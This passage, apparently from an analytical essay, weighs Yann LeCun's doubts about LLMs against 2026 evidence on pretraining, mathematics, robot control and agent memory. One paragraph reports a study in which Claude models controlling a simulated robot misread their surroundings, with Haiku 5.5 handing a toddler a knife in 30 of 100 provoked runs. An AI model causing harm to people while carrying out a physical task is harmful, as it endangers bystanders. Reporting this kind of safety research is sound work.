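It is less clear whether this counts as planning. LeCun's complaint is that LLMs can't predict the consequences of their actions, which he repeated in his 2026 podcast with Effron, according to French Tech Journal. A coding agent rarely has to, because it can run the program, read the error message and undo the change. Someone deciding where to put a bridge has to predict more of the consequences correctly beforehand. Success with software is good evidence that LLMs can pursue a goal over many steps, but weaker evidence that they could do so where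 mistakes are permanent.

### Improvement at the margin

In the March podcast, LeCun expanded on his claim about marginal improvement. He said companies had already trained LLMs on 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ tokens and were running out of natural text. They could generate synthetic data or hire thousands of people to fill gaps in the models' knowledge, but he said the costs were rising rapidly and the returns were "not that great". He described this as diminishing returns and declined to call it a wall.

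The clearest evidence on this comes from pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before any further training. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss record of its base models, measured on its own code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, calculated from these figures that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Under standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as developers add data and computing power, progress should have slowed.

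This covers one company and one kind of text. It also doesn't show that LeCun was wrong about pretraining at the time, since the slower period includes March 2025. But the diminishing returns he described were followed by a sharp acceleration within about a year.

In 2025 as well, LeCun seems to have overlooked a way for models to improve. Around the end of that year, antirez argued that the supply of text no longer limited scaling, because a model can also learn from problems whose answers a computer can check. If the task is to make a program run faster, for instance, a timer provides the reward, and the model can keep improving for a long time. When LeCun discussed running out of data on the podcast, he talked about synthetic text and hired experts but not this kind of training.

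### An exception for mathematics and code

LeCun had changed his position by the time he spoke in Seoul on 12 October 2026. He said that, outside mathematics and software development, current AI only replays knowledge people have accumulated (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He spoke about five weeks after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result and before the public refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

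LeCun said LLMs do well at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, while most information about the real world is much harder to predict than language (IT之家, *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026). At the same event, he said that AI can prove theorems but robots still struggle with chores that a 10-year-old can do without training (Jo, *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*, 2026).

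The explanation fits his older view that networks can predict discrete symbols more easily than video, but he doesn't appear to have drawn this conclusion from it in March 2025. In the podcast he gave programming as an example of a task for which generating and selecting works badly, and he said that most of the systems didn't understand basic logic. He made no exception for mathematics when he denied that LLMs could solve new problems. The closest he came was his remark about doctoral-level AI in BlockTempo's summary of the GTC talk. His podcast comment about a gigantic memory suggests that he was thinking of knowledge more than discovery.

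"Predictable" also poorly describes a proof that nobody had found in 167 years. LeCun's point about discrete symbols is stronger, but legal arguments and business plans consist of those too. Mathematics and code also share the property that a computer can often check the result. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. This fits the calculation above, in which the quality of the checker matters more than almost anything else.

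If LLMs are good at algebra because it uses discrete symbols, they should eventually be as good at choosing a research topic or a company's strategy, since people do these in words too. If they are good at it because answers can be checked, they should lag on strategy but improve quickly at physical tasks where a simulator can check whether an attempt worked. LeCun's remaining doubts about LLMs include their ability to understand the physical world and to ask good questions, and only the first has much to do with the difference between symbols and pixels.

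## The physical world and persistent memory

In July 2026, LeCun told a conference in Paris that LLMs were "completely useless, essentially" for real signals such as video and sensor readings, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*. On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, an LLM that could control a robot arm directly. Within weeks it was beating purpose-built robot models on some benchmarks. Even so, LeCun's position has held up better for the physical world than for mathematics, because robots can't yet do ordinary housework.

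### Tokens and continuous signals

LeCun argues that a finite list of tokens can't capture continuous, high-dimensional signals such as video. The usual reply, which came up at GTC, is that tokens can stand for anything.

The finite list is less limiting than it sounds. Three digits can give a position along a metre to the nearest millimetre, and a model can write more digits if a task needs them. Models that take in images as vectors don't need a finite list for the images.

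Predicting what the signals will do next is harder. A robot pouring water needs to know roughly when the cup will be full, and LeCun doubts that a model trained mainly on text can learn this. Robot control is a fair test because it is easy to see whether the robot spilled the water.

### From camera image to movement

Engineers first used LLMs to plan what a robot should do. In 2022, Google's SayCan system used an LLM to break a job like cleaning up a spill into steps such as fetching a rag, and other software produced the movements. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) says the movements turned out to be the bigger problem.

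A vision-language-action model, or VLA, produces the movements as well. Google researchers built the first one, RT-2, by taking an LLM that accepted images and training it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. A model of this kind works in a loop:

1. It receives a picture from the robot's camera and an instruction, such as moving a banana to the number 3.
2. It outputs a short sequence of numbers that give the next position and rotation of the gripper.
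3. Conventional software works out how the joints must turn to put the gripper there.
4. The camera takes a new picture, and the loop starts again.

The largest version of RT-2 managed only one to three commands a second, which is too slow for many tasks.

Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Google DeepMind announced on 10 November 2026, is a much more capable VLA. In a proof of concept on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot moved metal brackets from bins into containers in the order the line needed. One model controlled the arms and hands while another tracked the job. The robot succeeded 96% of the time, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), but Google did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long the trial lasted or how fast the line ran. If the 96% applies to single parts, about a third of ten-part kits would contain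 at least one mistake.

The model's laboratory results are uneven. It closed a toolbox lid 93% of the time, up from 0% for the previous model, but swept rubbish into a dustpan only 52% of the time, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026).

### LLMs at the controls

Vision-language-action models are weak evidence for or against LeCun's claim, because engineers train them on large amounts of robot data. Astra is a better test because it is a general-purpose LLM that people have connected to many kinds of robot without further training. OpenAI may have already given it some robot training, though. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), which ranks robot-control systems, finds that the newest LLMs control robots much better than their coding scores would predict. Playground suspects that the labs are now tuning them for robots, but can't confirm this from public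 results.

Several groups have measured how well these models do. O’Shei's *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains* (2026) describes a study by NVIDIA. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports the firm's own test in simulation. The robotics company XDOF ran 16 tasks on real two-armed robots, 30 times each, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) covers simpler trials with a single arm.

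| Test | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, handling objects | Simulation | GPT-6 Astra 74.8%, specialised robot models 51.0% |
| Artificial Analysis, ten household and industrial tasks | Simulated humanoid | GPT-6.2 Astra 61 of 100 |
| XDOF, 16 tasks | Real robots with two arms | GPT-6.2 Astra 41.2% |
| Playground, hardest tasks on one benchmark | Real robots | Top LLM about 10% |
| Putting a block into a bowl | Real arm | GPT-6 Astra 19 of 20 |
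| Fitting a round puzzle piece into its slot | Real arm | GPT-6 Astra 2 of 20 |

The tasks differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable, but the models clearly have difficulty with real objects and tight fits. NVIDIA's figure also depended on Astra writing code to control the robot. When Astra output movements directly, it scored 66.3% (宋, 2026, *OpenAI撤销机器人团队*), still well above the specialised models.

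In Artificial Analysis' test, each model practised every task in five scenes, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then faced ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra, the November successor to GPT-6 Astra, was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano and adding numbers on an abacus. But no model finished an attempt with even one item of laundry in the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack. This difference between arithmetic and housework is very much what LeCun would have predicted.

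The models are also very slow. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), researchers at the robot company Galbot had Astra make a simulated robot walk for 30 seconds. This took 250 calls to the model at about 40 seconds each, or roughly two and three-quarter hours of computation. The researchers paused the simulation during each call, which isn't possible with a real robot that is losing its balance.

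*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) examines Astra on 12 benchmarks and eight real robot set-ups. On a benchmark of precise two-handed tasks, Astra's success rate roughly tripled, to 81.9%, when the researchers allowed ten times as many steps. It often noticed that an action had failed and tried something else. Real robots have fewer chances to retry, because some mistakes, such as dropping a glass, can't be undone. Astra also struggled to tell whether it had physically completed a task, so the quality of whatever checks its work matters here, as it does in mathematics.

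LLMs can know something in words and still fail to apply it when controlling a robot. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports a test in which a model recognised a cooking pot but grasped it awkwardly until the researchers told it to use the handles. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) reports more serious failures. Claude models nearly always behaved safely when everyday situations were described in text, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling a simulated robot in the same situations. The small model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenes to provoke failures, so the results don't show how often such accidents would normally happen, but they do support LeCun's distinction between understanding language and understanding the world.

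However, LLMs are improving at physical tasks much faster than his argument suggests. XDOF's score for OpenAI's best model rose from 19.6% to 41.2% in two months. The new model could unfold a T-shirt, which earlier ones had failed to do in 143 attempts. This is more consistent with the idea that LLMs do well wherever someone can check the result than with the idea that they need discrete symbols.

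OpenAI seems to be betting on its general models. *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) reports that the company disbanded the team in November and moved its researchers to other teams. OpenAI was also losing money and preparing for a possible stock-market listing, so the decision is weak evidence about the technology. Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, has pointed out that companies working on factory floors gather site-specific data that general datasets can't reproduce (O'Shei).

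### Predicting pixels after all

LeCun's claim that predicting pixels has failed also needs qualifying. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, turns a text description into a scene that a user can move through at 24 frames a second. The scene stays consistent for a few minutes. NVIDIA's Cosmos models generate video for training robots and driverless cars. These systems avoid the blur that comes from averaging possible futures because they generate one future at a time.

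At the July conference, LeCun said that video generators get around unpredictability by inventing plausible details. That is true, and how much it matters depends on the use. Training a robot in a thousand different kitchens requires plausible inventions, but a robot deciding whether a particular shelf will hold a box needs the right answer about that shelf. It could generate several futures and choose an action that works in most of them, but it would use a lot of computation to generate irrelevant details, such as wallpaper.

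Astra has also built world models without generating any video. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player must work out the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state and planning its moves. This is a world model by LeCun's definition, and it leaves out irrelevant detail, as he recommends. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. An LLM can evidently learn a small world and plan in it, although these games are much easier to write rules for than a kitchen because they have clear states and wait for the player to move.

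### Driving and housework

IT之家 reported that in his Seoul talk, more than a month after Astra's release, LeCun also said that any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, yet nobody has built a Level 5 self-driving car. In July he had said that there were no domestic robots and that machines couldn't do what a 10-year-old, "or even what a cat", can do.

Level 5 means a car can drive itself anywhere a person could. Driverless taxis already carry paying passengers in several American and Chinese cities, but only in areas and conditions their operators have approved, which makes them Level 4. LeCun is right about Level 5, but his example makes driverless cars sound further off than they are, because it combines how well a car drives with how quickly it learned.

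Slow learning is less of a problem for a machine than for a person. Even if one car needs a million hours of practice, its maker can copy what it learned into every other car. Speed matters more when data are scarce or the situation is new, as in a home where someone has just moved the furniture.

The teenager also has some 16 years of experience of the world before the first driving lesson. LeCun would agree, since he thinks people learn to drive quickly because they already have a good world model. The fair comparison is therefore with the new practice a trained model needs, which has become quite small in some cases. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in July that a VLA small enough to run on a robot could adapt to a new robot body with a few hours of data. According to 机器之心, Wenli Xiao, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, gave Astra a video of a person doing a new task,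 and it did the same task with a robot arm on the first try. A single demonstration doesn't give us a success rate, but robots now seem to be further behind people in skill than in how much practice they need for simple tasks.

Housework is LeCun's strongest example. Even when LLMs complete the hardest tasks on real robots, each success takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115, according to Playground. Playground calculates that if progress continued at the pace of the past three months, the top system would complete nine in ten of these tasks within a year, for about $12 each. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would complete only about a quarter. The faster projection extrapolates from only three months of progress.

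*Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (徐, 2026) reports that Wang Xingxing, the founder of the robot maker Unitree, said in October that robots might be able to tidy a room on request by the end of 2026 or in 2027. Wang has a commercial interest in this forecast, and similar forecasts have a poor record. Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who said in 2005 that every household in the country would have one by 2020.

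The comparison with a cat is harder to judge, because cats jump and land far better than robots do but can't use an abacus.

### Returning to a project after a month

Suppose an agent spends a week rewriting a company's payroll program, and the company asks it to continue a month later. The agent could remember the earlier work through text kept in its context window, notes it can read, a compressed memory, or lasting changes to its weights. "Persistent memory" could mean any of these, and some work much better than others.

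A model's context window holds all the text it can read at once. Models' recall from the window is now very good. The programmer Simon Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and 96.3% on texts of up to a million, in an OpenAI test where a model has to tell apart eight similar items in a long text. But an agent that reads and writes 50 tokens a second fills a million-token window in under six hours, so a week's work wouldn't fit.

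Even a short record of what it has already done can help an agent complete a task. In the tests that 新智元 describes, Astra put a block into a box in all four layouts when it had this record, but in only two without it. In the other two, it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same failed movement.

Notes and other files last as long as the disk they are on, and they can greatly improve an agent's performance. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, Astra studied robot demonstrations before the test and chose what to save. On four tasks for a simulated humanoid, this raised its success rate from 70.8% to 90.8% with no change to its weights. The files held recorded movements and small programs as well as written advice, so an agent can store some skills that people would find hard to put into words.

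The notes helped less as the tasks became less like the demonstrations. The payroll agent would have a similar problem. If it never wrote down why it rejected a way of calculating overtime, it may well try that method again.

A compressed memory replaces a long history with something shorter. In one of ARC Prize's tests, the software around Astra preserved the model's reasoning between requests and condensed longer conversations, so Astra could reuse earlier work. Astra scored 99.9%, although the score doesn't show how much the memory contributed. Titans, a design that Google researchers published at the end of 2024, instead compresses with a small memory network that keeps learning as the model reads and gives more weight to surprising inputs. The payroll agent could use a compressed memory after a month if someone had saved it, but the compression might have dropped the overtime rule.

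Lasting changes to the weights would most closely resemble how people improve with practice. Developers make such changes whenever they train a model further, and a company could do this with its payroll records. Doing it continually as the agent works is difficult. Training a neural network on new material tends to damage what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A firm that serves millions of customers from one model would also have to keep each customer's changes separate. In the Astra robot study and Artificial Analysis' test, what carried over from practice was stored in files.

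Agents with files can already use information long after they first came across it, but their experience mostly doesn't change what they can do without looking anything up. Whether they meet LeCun's demand depends on which of these he wanted. The payroll agent would come back capable and with excellent notes, but otherwise new to the job. LeCun's own approach has not solved this either, since V-JEPA 2 did not learn from its attempts while controlling the robot arms.

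Storing information is also easier than using it at the right moment. In a simulated home where events continued while Astra was reasoning, it focused on its current step and could fail to account for changes it had made earlier, such as leaving a refrigerator open.
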